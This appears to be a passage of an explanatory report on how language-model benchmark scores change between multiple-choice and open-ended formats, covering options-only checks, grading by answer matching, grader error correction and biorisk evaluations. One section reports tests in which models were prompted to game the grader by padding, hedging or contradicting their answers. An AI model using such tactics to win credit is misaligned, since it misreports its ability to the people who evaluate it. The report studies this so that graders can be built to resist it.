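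| Cues in the options alone | It notices that iron is the only option that isn't a vitamin and guesses among the rest, without using the stem |

Working backwards helps most in mathematics. Solving x³ − 4x = 48 takes some algebra, but if the options are 2, 3, 4 and 6, the model only has to try each number to find that 4 works.

Guessing requires no knowledge, while elimination here requires knowing three facts about nutrition. A forced-choice score combines all six, so the gap between it and an open-ended score is hard to interpret without further tests.

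### The same questions with and without the list

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared the two formats across 27 models and 15 benchmarks. They started from multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and dropped questions that can't be answered without the options, such as those with "which of the following" in the stem. They also added answer options to mathematics and programming questions that normally have open answers, taking most of the distractors from the wrong answers of 60 open-weight models. They then varied what each model saw and when it could reason.

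| What the model sees | When it reasons |
|---|---|
| Options without the stem | After seeing the options |
| Stem and options together | After seeing both |
| Stem only | Before writing an open answer |
| Stem first, options later | Before the options appear, and in some runs again afterwards |

Every model above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when it saw the options before reasoning than when it saw only the stem. The gap was larger for reasoning models. Random guessing can't explain a gap this large on four-option items, because it adds at most 25 points, even for a model that knows nothing.

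Correcting near misses explains only part of the gain from showing the options. When a reasoning model answered a question correctly only with the options shown, the correct option was the one closest to its wrong open answer in about 23% of cases. The share was much higher for some small models without built-in reasoning, reaching 86% for Gemma-3-12B.

The marking may also explain some of the gap. A program accepted an open answer only if it was a number or expression equal to the one in the answer key, so it could reject a correct answer that was worded differently (see the next section).

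### The exploitation formula

To remove the part that guessing can explain, Raman and colleagues define *exploitation* as

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k,

where A_MC is the accuracy with options, A_FT is the accuracy on open-ended answers and k is the number of options. For a model that scores 80% with four options and 55% without them,

E = (0.80 − 0.25) − 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.55 − 0.4125 = 0.1375.

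The model scores 55% on open-ended questions and 80% with options. If it knew 55% of the answers and guessed at random on the other 45%, as the knows-or-guesses model assumes, it would score 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 66.25% with options. Guessing therefore explains 11.25 points of the 25-point gap, and E in the formula is the remaining 13.75 points.

E is a poor basis for ranking models because its maximum depends on the open-ended score, A_FT. A model with a perfect score on four-option items has an E of 0.75 × (1 − A_FT). OpenAI's o3 got 77.3% of the open-ended questions right, so its E on four-option items could not exceed 17 points. A small model that got 50% right could reach 37.5 points. Raman and colleagues found the highest E values among reasoning models with fewer than 32 billion parameters. They attributed this partly to such a ceiling, since nearly all the reasoning models scored above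 90% with options.

### Is the remainder illegitimate?

Several of the six routes rely on both the options and underlying knowledge, so Raman and colleagues go too far when they describe a positive E as "accuracy that relies on the options rather than underlying knowledge". Suppose the model in the example can rule out two distractors on every question it can't answer openly. It would then guess between the remaining two options and score 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 77.5%. Partial knowledge alone would produce an E of 11.25 points, most of the 13.75 in the example.

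Recognizing the correct option takes knowledge, though a weaker form than recalling the answer. A model that works backwards from the options shows that it can check a solution, which is a different skill from finding one. A model that can only check solutions could help a chemist who already has a shortlist of candidate compounds, but not someone without one.

The open-ended score can also be too low. The options show what kind of answer is expected, such as a unit, a level of detail or one of several correct names. Without them, a model with the relevant knowledge may answer a slightly different question. Part of E is then due to a fault in the open-ended version of the test.

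Accuracy gained from cues in the options is the hardest kind to count as capability, but even using those cues can require expertise, as the legal items below show. E is best read as the amount of accuracy that needs an explanation. Whether that accuracy is relevant depends on whether users will have a list of candidate answers to give the model.

### Two more recent comparisons

The gaps are smaller in two studies from 2026 that used language models to mark the open answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) removed the options from questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard graduate-level science questions, without changing the subject matter. Five models judged each answer by majority vote, and none judged its own. For the 11 models in both runs, mean accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.51, and the best model's accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.77.

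*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested five models on 50 MMLU items, with and without answer options. Each model answered every item directly and through a set-up that combined three separate attempts, giving 500 answers per format. Accuracy was 85.4% with options and 76.2% without, a difference of 9.2 points. All five models did better with options, by 7 to 11 points.

The exploitation formula splits these gaps as follows.

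| Comparison | With options | Without | Gap | Explained by guessing | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, mean of 11 models | 66% | 51% | 15 points | 12 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond, best model | 91% | 77% | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| MMLU, five models | 85.4% | 76.2% | 9.2 | 6 | 3 |

On average, random guessing could account for most of the gap in both studies. The best model on GPQA Diamond had a similar gap to the average model but fewer questions to guess on, so guessing could explain less of its gap. This fits the finding that stronger models get more out of the options, though one model on one test is weak evidence.

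Both results are uncertain because they depend on which questions are included. Chen could use only questions with complete judgements, and in the open-ended run, 79 of 130 had answers from all 18 models. The missing questions were harder, so the true open-ended accuracy is probably lower. In the MMLU comparison, the stems of three items referred to options that the open-ended version didn't show. Leaving these items out reduced the gap in the direct runs from 8.8 points to 6.0, about the gap that guessing would produce.

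Chen also counted questions that every model got wrong. There were 10 among the 79 in the open-ended format, but essentially none when the options were present. If 18 models guess independently among four options, the chance that all of them miss is 0.75¹⁸, or about 0.6%, so at least one will almost always get the question right even if none can answer it without the options. The open-ended count falls to 3 if one judge is enough to mark an answer correct and rises to 19 if all the judges must agree that it is.

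These results make it doubtful that a gap of 30 to 40 points is typical of current models. But the studies differ in their models, questions and marking, so they can't show which difference matters most.

As a control, Gringras included factual questions about AI. Accuracy on them was 77.0% with options and 76.0% without. But there were only 10 questions, and the 95% interval for the change runs from −16 to +15 points. That interval includes the 9.2-point drop on MMLU, so the control can't show that some factual tests are unaffected by format.

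### When the options lower the score

On BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, Gringras found the opposite effect: 94.3% of answers counted as safe with options and 99.2% without. An earlier forum post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, gave the figure with options as 83.0%, making the gap more than three times as large as in the paper.

Scores also rose without options on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 79.3% to 85.0%. Listing the misconceptions among the options may make the model more likely to choose them, but the study didn't test this. Because a program read the chosen letter while a language model judged the open answers, neither change is purely an effect of the options.

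Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) give a stronger counterexample in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*. They used stories in which people move objects between containers and sometimes deceive each other. The model has to work out where one person thinks another believes an object is. The answer is always a container named in the story, so open answers are easy to mark.

| Model | With options | Without options |
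|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 54.9% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 48.1% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 55.7% | 51.0% |

Gong and colleagues read some of the models' reasoning and found that the models searched for reasons to support one option or another when options were shown, but followed the story step by step when they weren't. E is negative for both reasoning models because they scored lower with options than their open-ended accuracy would predict, even assuming no guessing.

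Another possible explanation is that showing the options lowered scores mainly by making the models reason for too long. The study limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever it could, and DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is roughly that limit. If the options prompted longer reasoning, some replies may have been cut off before reaching an answer. With the options still shown, capping Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and then forcing an answer raised its score to 70.6%, higher than removing the options did.

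### Answering without the question

An *options-only score* is a model's accuracy when it sees the options but not the question. If the options contained no clues, the model would score at chance. Raman and colleagues found that most models beat chance, and that every reasoning model scored higher than every non-reasoning model. Qwen3-32B had the highest average, 13 points above chance. On PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, all but one of the reasoning models scored above 80% without seeing the question, probably because only one option describes a sensible action.

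Models can differ widely on the same items. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. Shown only the options, in eight random orders per item, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the right answer 38.3% of the time. Its correct answers were concentrated in a minority of items, and it got 1,419 items right all eight times, where random guessing would average 0.2.

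Ovcharov then removed every item that Haiku had answered correctly at least five times out of eight, leaving 8,128. The table gives the options-only scores of several models on those items. The third column gives the score a model would get from its preference for certain positions alone. This is the share of the model's answers at each letter multiplied by the share of correct answers at that letter, summed over the four letters.

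| Model | Options-only score | Expected from position preference | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B shows why the third column is necessary. It answered A on 92% of the items, and A happened to be correct for 29% of them, so its score looks better than chance.

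The large excesses probably come from knowledge of the law. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and two of the options translate as "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first is a phrase from the Civil Code, so a model that has learned the code can identify it without reading the question. Memory of the published exam doesn't seem to be the cause. Ovcharov asked models to reproduce a hidden distractor from each item, and they were no more likely to answer an item correctly without the question when they had reproduced its distractor.

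Explicit reasoning didn't clearly help either. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to work step by step raised its options-only score from 34.3% to 38.8% on 400 items, but that difference could be due to chance. The same instruction clearly helped when the question was present. The reasoning models in the 2025 study may therefore have scored higher because they are better models in general.

Subtracting the excess from a model's ordinary score would be wrong. GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% on a sample of the remaining items when it was given the question, and with the question it could presumably also have answered many of the items it got right from the options alone, without relying on clues in the options. An options-only score shows how many items a model can get right without the question, which is an upper limit on how many it got right that way in the ordinary test.

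### Why harder distractors don't reliably close the gap

Adding distractors reduces how much a model gains from guessing. For a model with an open-ended accuracy of 55%, going from four options to ten cuts the expected gain from 11.25 points to 4.5. But the correct answer is still among the options, so the model can recognise it or work backwards from it, and trying ten numbers in an equation is barely harder than trying four.

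More distractors can also bring new cues. MMLU-Pro is a version of MMLU with harder questions and ten options instead of four. Raman and colleagues compared chance-corrected options-only scores on the two benchmarks. MMLU-Pro gave most models fewer usable cues, but models without built-in reasoning still scored roughly 5 to 10% on the corrected scale. The two Mistral models scored higher on MMLU-Pro's options than on MMLU's. Reasoning models scored higher on MMLU-Pro's options than the other models did on MMLU's.

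How hard a distractor is depends on the model taking the test. Ovcharov's filter kept the items on which Haiku chose a wrong option, so Haiku fell below chance, but GPT-5.6 could still answer half of the items blind. A developer who filters a test with one model and then reports that model's score on it will underestimate the model.

Ovcharov replaced the distractors with real statements of law, taken from the correct answers to other questions. Sonnet 4.6's options-only score on 197 items fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected by chance. This replacement failed in a different way, because the options still contain a cue. Anyone who knows about it can improve their odds by avoiding the option that looks best.

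Options gave no clue to the answer only when they had no content of their own. The four-option items in LEXam, a benchmark from Swiss law exams, list several statements in the stem and have options such as "i and iii". Given these options without the question, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8%, slightly below chance. This design removes cues from the options themselves, but a model given the stem can still rule out statements it can identify as false. These items also have to be rewritten to work as open questions, because the stem contains the candidate statements.

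### Three checks to run

In an options-only check, the tester hides the stem and asks the model to choose the most likely answer. The check has to use the model under evaluation, since a clean result from another model is weak evidence about this one. Each item should appear in all K rotations of its K options, so that a model that ignores their content averages exactly 1/K, however strongly it prefers one position. Ovcharov did something similar by moving the correct answer through all four positions on 400 items. Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2% when the correct answer was at A and 65.0% when it was at D, so a single order could have given a score far from the 35.7% average.

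A score clearly above or below chance means that the options carry information. The tester can then report accuracy separately for the items the model solves blind in every rotation and for the remaining items. Accuracy on the remaining items shouldn't replace the overall score, for the same reason as with Haiku.

In one format, the model works through the question and writes an open answer before it sees the options. The tester then shows the options and asks for a letter, with no further reasoning. The model can still recognize the right answer or correct a near miss, but it mostly can't eliminate options or work backwards from them. Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores remained a good proxy for open-ended performance when models could reason only before seeing the options.

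The second step can lose correct answers. Qwen2.5-32B had the right open answer but then chose the wrong letter 67.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for Llama-3-8B. The study therefore counted an item as correct if either the open answer or the letter was right. To isolate what a model gains by reasoning over the stem and options together, it used

E_QMC = (A_QMC − A_MC-only) − (A_S − 1/k),

where A_QMC is the accuracy with stem and options together, A_MC-only is the options-only score and A_S is the either-way score. If these are 80%, 33% and 62% on four-option items, the result is 0.47 − 0.37 = 0.10. All but one of the models in this analysis had a positive value. The formula is probably conservative, because it subtracts all of the options-only gain from the first score even though the model could use the same cues when choosing its letter.

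Many reasoning models can't answer without reasoning again, which defeats the purpose of the second step. Testers can switch reasoning off for that step in the Qwen3 models. For a model without such a switch, scoring the open answer from the first step is safer.

The check also needs questions with a narrow range of right answers. When Gong and colleagues hid the options during reasoning, accuracy rose on the stories about containers but not on two other tests of social understanding. On those tests, which include questions such as why one child smiles at another, the models often settled on a reasonable explanation that wasn't among the options.

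Raman and colleagues put a "none of the above" option in every item, replacing the correct answer on 1/k of the items and a random distractor on the others. They worded it "No other option is correct" because the options were in random order. Reasoning models that worked through the stem before seeing these options were 2 to 15 points less accurate than when they saw the stem and the ordinary options together.

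Part of such a drop can come from a model's bias toward or against "none of the above." With the question stem hidden, reasoning models picked it 56% of the time, about twice as often as it was right, and often treated the task as a trick question in their written reasoning. The models in the 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues chose it too rarely. Even a highly capable model can't score above 75% on four-option items if it never chooses this option.

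The tester should therefore report how often the model picks "none of the above" when that option is correct and how often when it is incorrect. For the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, these rates were 58% and 6%, so it used the option selectively but still chose a listed wrong answer on many items where "none of the above" was correct. Raman and colleagues say that most reasoning models followed this pattern, but QwQ-32B had rates of 36% and 37%, so it did not distinguish the two cases. The figures for the two larger Phi-4 reasoning models are unusable because they imply that "none of the above" was correct on about 98% of the items.

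The open answers from the previous check can show why a model fails items whose correct option is missing. If the model wrote "vitamin C" in its open answer but then chose iron over "none of the above", it knew the answer and mishandled the "none of the above" option. If its open answer was wrong but it chose "Ascorbic acid" whenever that was listed, its score on the item depended on seeing the answer.

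## Turning a multiple-choice test into an open-ended one

Deleting the options from a prompt is easy. Most of the work in the conversion goes into making sure that each question still has one answer and that a grader can recognise it. The procedure has six steps:

1. Find the items whose stem makes sense without the options.
2. Rewrite the other items or drop them.
3. Decide what counts as a correct answer.
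4. Choose a grader, which can be a program or a language model.
5. Have people mark a random sample of the answers, and compare their marks with the grader's.
6. Rerun the forced-choice test on the surviving items only.

The scurvy item passes the first step unchanged. The wording "Which of the following prevents scurvy?" would fail, and shortening it to "What prevents scurvy?" wouldn't help, because that question has dozens of right answers.

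### How many items survive

The easiest filter is a search for telltale phrases. Raman and colleagues removed stems that mention the options, then every remaining stem that didn't end in a full stop or a question mark. The second rule loses some usable items, because it also discards unfinished sentences that a model could complete without seeing the options.

A language model can filter questions by finer criteria. The filter in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) rejects stems that ask which option "best describes" something, since the best of four descriptions may not be the best possible one. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to screen 4,958 medical questions and drop those that ask for the false statement or have options that refer to one another. The filter in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026)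 keeps unfinished sentences if the continuation is clear from the stem.

Ambiguous questions are harder to catch. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had two annotators rate whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and had only one right answer. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) relied on phrases alone to screen questions.

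| Test | Filter | Before | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Phrases and sentence endings (Raman and colleagues) | 12,032 | 7,130 (59%) |
| Suite of older benchmarks | The same | – | 62.81% |
| MMLU-Pro | Rating by DeepSeek-V3 (Chandak and colleagues) | about 12,000 | about 5,500 (46%) |
| Sample of those 5,500 | Two annotators | 800 | 493 (62%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Two annotators | 198 | 126 (64%) |
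| GPQA Diamond | Phrases (Khatore and colleagues) | 198 | 198 (100%) |

The phrase search removed nothing from GPQA Diamond, although the annotators rejected 72 of its questions. The suite's figure makes the older benchmarks look more suitable than they are, because the suite's makers had already removed many unsuitable questions. For MMLU-Pro, the model's rating and the annotators' check together suggest that somewhat under a third of the questions are suitable. That estimate is rough because the sample of 800 was balanced across subjects. *In-Place Feedback* (2025), which reuses the 493 questions, describes them as those left after manual filtering of the 5,500. That would mean 9% were kept, but the annotators only looked at 800.

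Rewriting makes some items usable without their options but can change their difficulty. "Which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy?" is easier than the original stem because the word "vitamin" rules out iron. To prevent this, the rewriting prompt in *Calibrated?* (2026) forbids hints, new terminology and any change in medical difficulty. Items with options such as "i and iii" need another approach. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) turns these into multiple-response items by asking the model to list the correct statements.

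### Comparing the formats on the same items

Suppose 60% of a test's items are kept for the open-ended version, and a model's forced-choice accuracy is 85% on those items and 65% on the rest, or 77% overall. If the model then scores 75% on the open-ended version, removing the options seems to lower its score by 2 points, but on the same items the drop is 10 points. When the kept items are harder than the rest, comparing with the full-test score makes the drop look too large.

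Filtering changes what a test covers and can change how models rank. The MMLU-Pro questions that Chandak and colleagues kept include far fewer from law, psychology and history than the full test, and a larger share have numerical answers. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B fell considerably in the rankings when all of MMLU-Pro became open-ended, but not when the comparison used only the filtered questions.

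The grader can also limit which questions are compared. Raman and colleagues ran their grading program on the answer key and compared the formats only on questions whose key it could process, mostly those with numbers or formulas as answers. A model can often work backwards from the options on such questions, so the 30 to 40 point gap they found for larger models may be wider than it would be on questions answered in words.

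### Deciding what counts as correct

On a multiple-choice test, the right option only has to be better than the distractors, but an open-ended test needs rules for grading answers that nobody anticipated. The tester should set these rules before seeing any answers.

Even numerical answers need a rule for what counts as a match. Raman and colleagues used a program that rounds the reference answer to as many decimal places as the model gives. If the reference is 2.887, the program accepts 2.89 and rejects 2.8871 as falsely precise. But the published code turns "3" into 3.0 before counting decimal places, so it rounds the reference to 2.9 instead of 3 and marks the answer wrong. Chandak and colleagues allowed a relative error of 1%, which accepts 2.8871 and rejects 3.

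Answers that are more specific than the reference are harder to grade. Suppose a question asks what causes scurvy, the reference answer is "a vitamin deficiency", and the model writes "vitamin C deficiency". The grading prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) accepts any answer that implies the reference, so it accepts this one, but it also accepts "vitamin D deficiency", which is false. The grader in *SanSi* (2026) accepts extra words that only add detail but labels a narrower answer "partial", which counts as wrong. "Vitamin C deficiency" fits both descriptions, so it could be marked right or wrong.

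The tester can avoid this by making the reference as specific as the question requires, here "lack of vitamin C", and listing accepted synonyms such as ascorbic acid. An answer that offers several candidates, such as "vitamin C or vitamin D", should count as wrong, because otherwise a model could score by listing every plausible answer. *SanSi* has a separate label for such hedged answers, so the tester can count them.

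### Choosing a grader

| Grader | What it checks | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether the answer has the same text as the reference | Synonyms, such as "vitamin C" for "ascorbic acid" |
| Symbolic equivalence | Whether two numbers or formulas are equal | Answers in words, or in notation the program can't process |
| Model with a reference | Whether the answer means the same as the reference | Questions with several different right answers, and mistakes in the key |
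| Model without a reference | Whether the answer is right | Questions the grader can't answer itself |
| Model with a rubric | Whether the answer makes each of the points on a list | Good answers that the list didn't foresee |

The third method is called *answer matching*. Chandak and colleagues compared it with several alternatives on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, because a symbolic program can check those answers reliably. They measured each method's agreement with the program by *Scott's π*:

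π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of items on which the two agree, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each marks an answer correct. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement is no better than chance. If 70% of the answers are right, a grader that marks every answer correct has 70% agreement but a π of −0.18.

The table gives the results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B.

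| Method | π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary forced choice | 0.26 |
| String scoring | 0.07 |

A grader with 1.7 billion parameters and the answer key did much better than one with 671 billion parameters and no key. The last three rows are different tests of Qwen2.5-7B rather than ways of grading its open answers. Their low values don't show that forced choice is noisy, because a gap between the two scores is enough to limit π. If a model scores 52% on open answers and 80% with options, π can't exceed 0.38, even if the model gets every question right with options that it got right without them.

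The study used human judgments as the standard for grading answers in words. The two annotators marked 800 answers on MMLU-Pro and 792 on GPQA Diamond, all from four models. The agreement figures cover only the items that survived filtering. The larger matchers, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, agreed with a human about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and Qwen3-4B came close. When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini graded without a reference, more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers.

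These results are good evidence that a recent model can apply an answer key much as a person would, but they can't show that the key is right. The annotators were two of the paper's authors, and on such specialised questions they could only compare each answer with the reference, as the matcher does. The agreement figures also come from questions chosen for having one clear answer, so the graders would probably do worse on a less carefully filtered test.

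Removing the options also changed how the 17 models ranked. Smaller commercial chat models such as GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell considerably on GPQA Diamond. Replacing the matcher with either of two others did not change the rankings significantly. The open-ended test cost no more to run than the multiple-choice one, because models wrote longer replies when they saw options. They often solved the problem first, then started again if their result wasn't listed.

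### Can a model talk its way past the matcher?

Khatore and colleagues tested whether models could game the grader, which the 2025 study didn't do. They prompted two models to pad their answers, hedge when unsure, or put the correct answer first and contradict it later. They report that none of these tactics raised scores, except when the small model Gemma-2-2B was the matcher on GPQA Diamond. That matcher was generally too lenient and sometimes accepted every answer in a subset.

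Their own figures for hedged answers on GPQA Diamond are less clear-cut. When the matchers gave partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1, hedging slightly raised the average in seven of eight comparisons for one of the two models, Qwen2.5-7B. When the matchers gave a verdict of correct or incorrect, and Gemma-2-2B was left out, hedging raised the average in only 2 of 12 comparisons, both times by a trivial amount. That supports their advice to use a binary verdict. But the hedging was mild. In the example they print, the model leaves out the number the question asks for and answers vaguely, which would lose marks with any strict grader. A model trained against a particular matcher could find more effective ways to get undeserved credit.

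### Checking the grader against people

A good first check is to give the grader answers that are obviously right or wrong. *SanSi* reports that its grader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, accepted all 9,144 answers identical to the reference and rejected all 499 answers taken from other questions. A grader that fails this check is useless, but passing is little evidence that it can judge answers that are close but wrong.

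Consistency is also weak evidence. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), graders repeated their verdict on 99.7% of answers with a reference and on 97.3% without one. A grader without a reference can therefore be almost perfectly repeatable while making the kind of errors that Chandak and colleagues found. Agreement among several graders has the same limit, since they can share a mistake. The five judges that Chen used for the open-ended GPQA Diamond run agreed with one another to a kappa of between 0.73 and 0.92. (Kappa, like π, corrects for chance.)

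The tester therefore needs people to mark answers without knowing the grader's verdict or which model wrote the answer. These human marks can also help the tester choose a grader. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual recall, uses a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as its grader because that model matched human marks better than three others, including GPT-5.

The forced-choice run also needs careful scoring. Chen initially used a program that identified the chosen option by taking the first letter it found in the reply. Llama 4 Maverick's measured accuracy was off by 26 points as a result, and the average error across the models was 5 points. An error of that size could create or hide a typical format gap.

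### Correcting the score for grader errors

Two figures from the human check describe the grader. Its *sensitivity* is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true accuracy is p, the share of answers the grader accepts is

observed = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for p, which gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, a formula from epidemiology for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

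p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the observed score is 58% and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected score p is 0.53 / 0.87, or about 61%. The correction raises the score because the grader rejected more right answers than it accepted wrong ones.

The two figures are estimates, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval that accounts for their uncertainty. Suppose the 58% comes from 1,000 answers, and people marked a separate 200, 120 of them right and 80 wrong. The corrected score then has a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 66%. If the two figures were known exactly, the interval would be about 57% to 64%, so having people mark more answers would narrow it noticeably.

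The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how well the grader separates right answers from wrong ones. As it shrinks, any error in the estimates changes the result more. If the true accuracy is 61%, overestimating specificity by 3 points raises the result by about 1.3 points when the denominator is 0.87, but by about 2.6 points when it is 0.45. The formula can also return impossible values. With the grader in the example, an observed score of 3% becomes −2%, so the tester should report an interval starting at zero.

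*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using the same grader sensitivity and specificity for several models. Suppose two models each have an observed score of 58%, and the grader's specificity is 0.95 for both. If its sensitivity is 0.97 for the first model's short answers and 0.87 for the second model's long lists, their true accuracies are 58% and 65%. Using a shared sensitivity of 0.92 would give an estimate of 61% for both.

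*When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (2026) found such a difference when it compared two memory systems for AI agents. A person marked the answers to questions on which the grader had accepted one system's answer and rejected the other's, and agreed with 81% of the grader's verdicts. The grader had been more lenient with the first system's short answers than with the second system's lists. Because the check covered only disputed questions, the 81% figure doesn't measure the grader's overall accuracy. To estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity, the tester should have a person mark a random sample of each model's answers.

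### Refusals and unfinished answers

An open-ended test gives a model more ways to leave a question unanswered than a forced-choice test. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and 320 incorrectly. The other 80 replies are refusals, admissions of ignorance or reasoning cut off by the length limit. The model scores 60% if the tester counts all 80 as wrong and about 65% if the tester leaves them out. It would have scored 68% if it had answered all 80 correctly.

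Testers should count these cases separately because they have different remedies. They can rerun truncated replies with a higher limit. Whether a model admits ignorance can depend on the instructions. *AA-Omniscience* tells models to answer only if they are confident, which suits a test of reliability. A comparison with forced choice should instead ask for a best guess. Otherwise, the two formats will differ in whether they encourage guessing as well as in whether they show options. After a refusal, rewording the request may show whether the model knows the answer.

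Deciding whether a response is a refusal is also a grading task. Gringras found that using a keyword search instead of a language model to identify refusals would have changed the conclusion in four of five cases and sometimes reversed it.

Unfinished reasoning is also risky to grade, because it may mention the right answer as one of several possibilities. Chandak and colleagues had reasoning models put their final answer between markers and graded only that part. Graders can also run out of tokens. Khatore and colleagues had to allow Qwen3-4B 200 tokens to grade an answer with a single number, because it wrote an explanation first and a lower limit cut off the verdict. The correction formula should cover only the answers the grader marked, with missing answers counted afterwards.

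### Multiple-response items as a middle course

A multiple-response item keeps the options and needs no model as grader, but is hard to get right by guessing. Five options have 31 non-empty subsets, so a random choice among them is right 1 time in 31. If the prompt says that at least two options are correct, 26 subsets remain. But the model still has the advantages of seeing the right answers on the list.

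The usual rule gives credit only for an exact match, so a model that is right about four options and wrong about the fifth gets no credit for the item. If a model judges each of five options correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets 77% of the items right. At 90% per option the score is 59%, and at 80% it is 33%.

The score also depends on how many options a model tends to select. Xu and colleagues built SATA-Bench from 1,604 questions with at least two correct options each, in fields such as law, biomedicine and news. *Precision* is the share of selected options that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct options that the model selects.

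| Model | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Selected minus correct, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.8% | 87.5% | 81.2% | −0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.5% | 85.5% | 85.7% | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.9% | 89.6% | 60.6% | −1.12 |

No model did better than o3, though all the models date from 2025 or earlier. Llama 3.1 70B tied for the highest precision but had the lowest exact-match score of any model that wrote out its answers. The options it chose were usually correct, but it left out more than one correct option per question. This resembles a tendency to answer "no" on yes-no questions.

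Telling three of the models how many options were correct raised their average exact match from 33% to 54%. Some of that gain comes from having fewer possible answers, since nine options have 511 non-empty subsets but only 84 that contain exactly three options. When each question was converted into several single-answer items, the models got every item right for 46% of the original questions.

If the tester works from letter probabilities, the rule for turning them into a set of answers can affect the score more than the choice of model does. Phi3-7B scored 3.0% when it selected every letter above a fixed probability and 25.5% when it answered yes or no for each option. It reached 29.3% with *Choice Funnel*, which selects the most probable option, removes it from the list and queries the model again until a stopping rule applies. An adapted version of the PriDe correction lowered exact-match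 scores for all seven models tested, so a correction that works on single-answer items may not work on items with several correct answers.

In a stricter variant, which Chandak and colleagues take from the Virology Capabilities Test (see the next section), the model judges every option separately. Qwen2.5-7B scored about 50% on the MATH problems in this multiple-response format, close to the 52% from its open answers. But the π of 0.43 shows that the model often succeeded on different items in the two formats, so similar scores don't mean that the two tests are interchangeable.

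Partial credit recovers some of the information that exact match discards. The *Jaccard index* divides the number of correct options selected by the number of options that are either selected or correct. If A, C and D are correct and the model selects A and C, it scores 2/3. But indiscriminate answers also earn credit, since selecting all five options would score 3/5.

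## Answer formats in tests used for threshold judgements

Threshold judgements rely on question tests most heavily in biology, where nobody can test a model by letting its users try to make a pathogen. Developers instead ask the model questions that would come up in such work and compare its score with those of human experts. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) of the research institute Epoch AI counted how much of the published evidence took this form. They classed an evaluation as a benchmark if it asked closed-ended questions that a program could mark.

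| Developer | Model | Benchmarks | All biology evaluations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 5 | 80% |

These shares depend on what counts as one evaluation. Anthropic used four parts of LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice tests on biological research tasks, and Ho and Berg counted them as one. Counting them separately gives 7 out of 13, or 54%. The shares also don't show how much each result influenced the developer's judgement. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain biological or similar weapons. Its evidence included trials with human participants as well as benchmarks.

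### The four tests behind OpenAI's "High" rating

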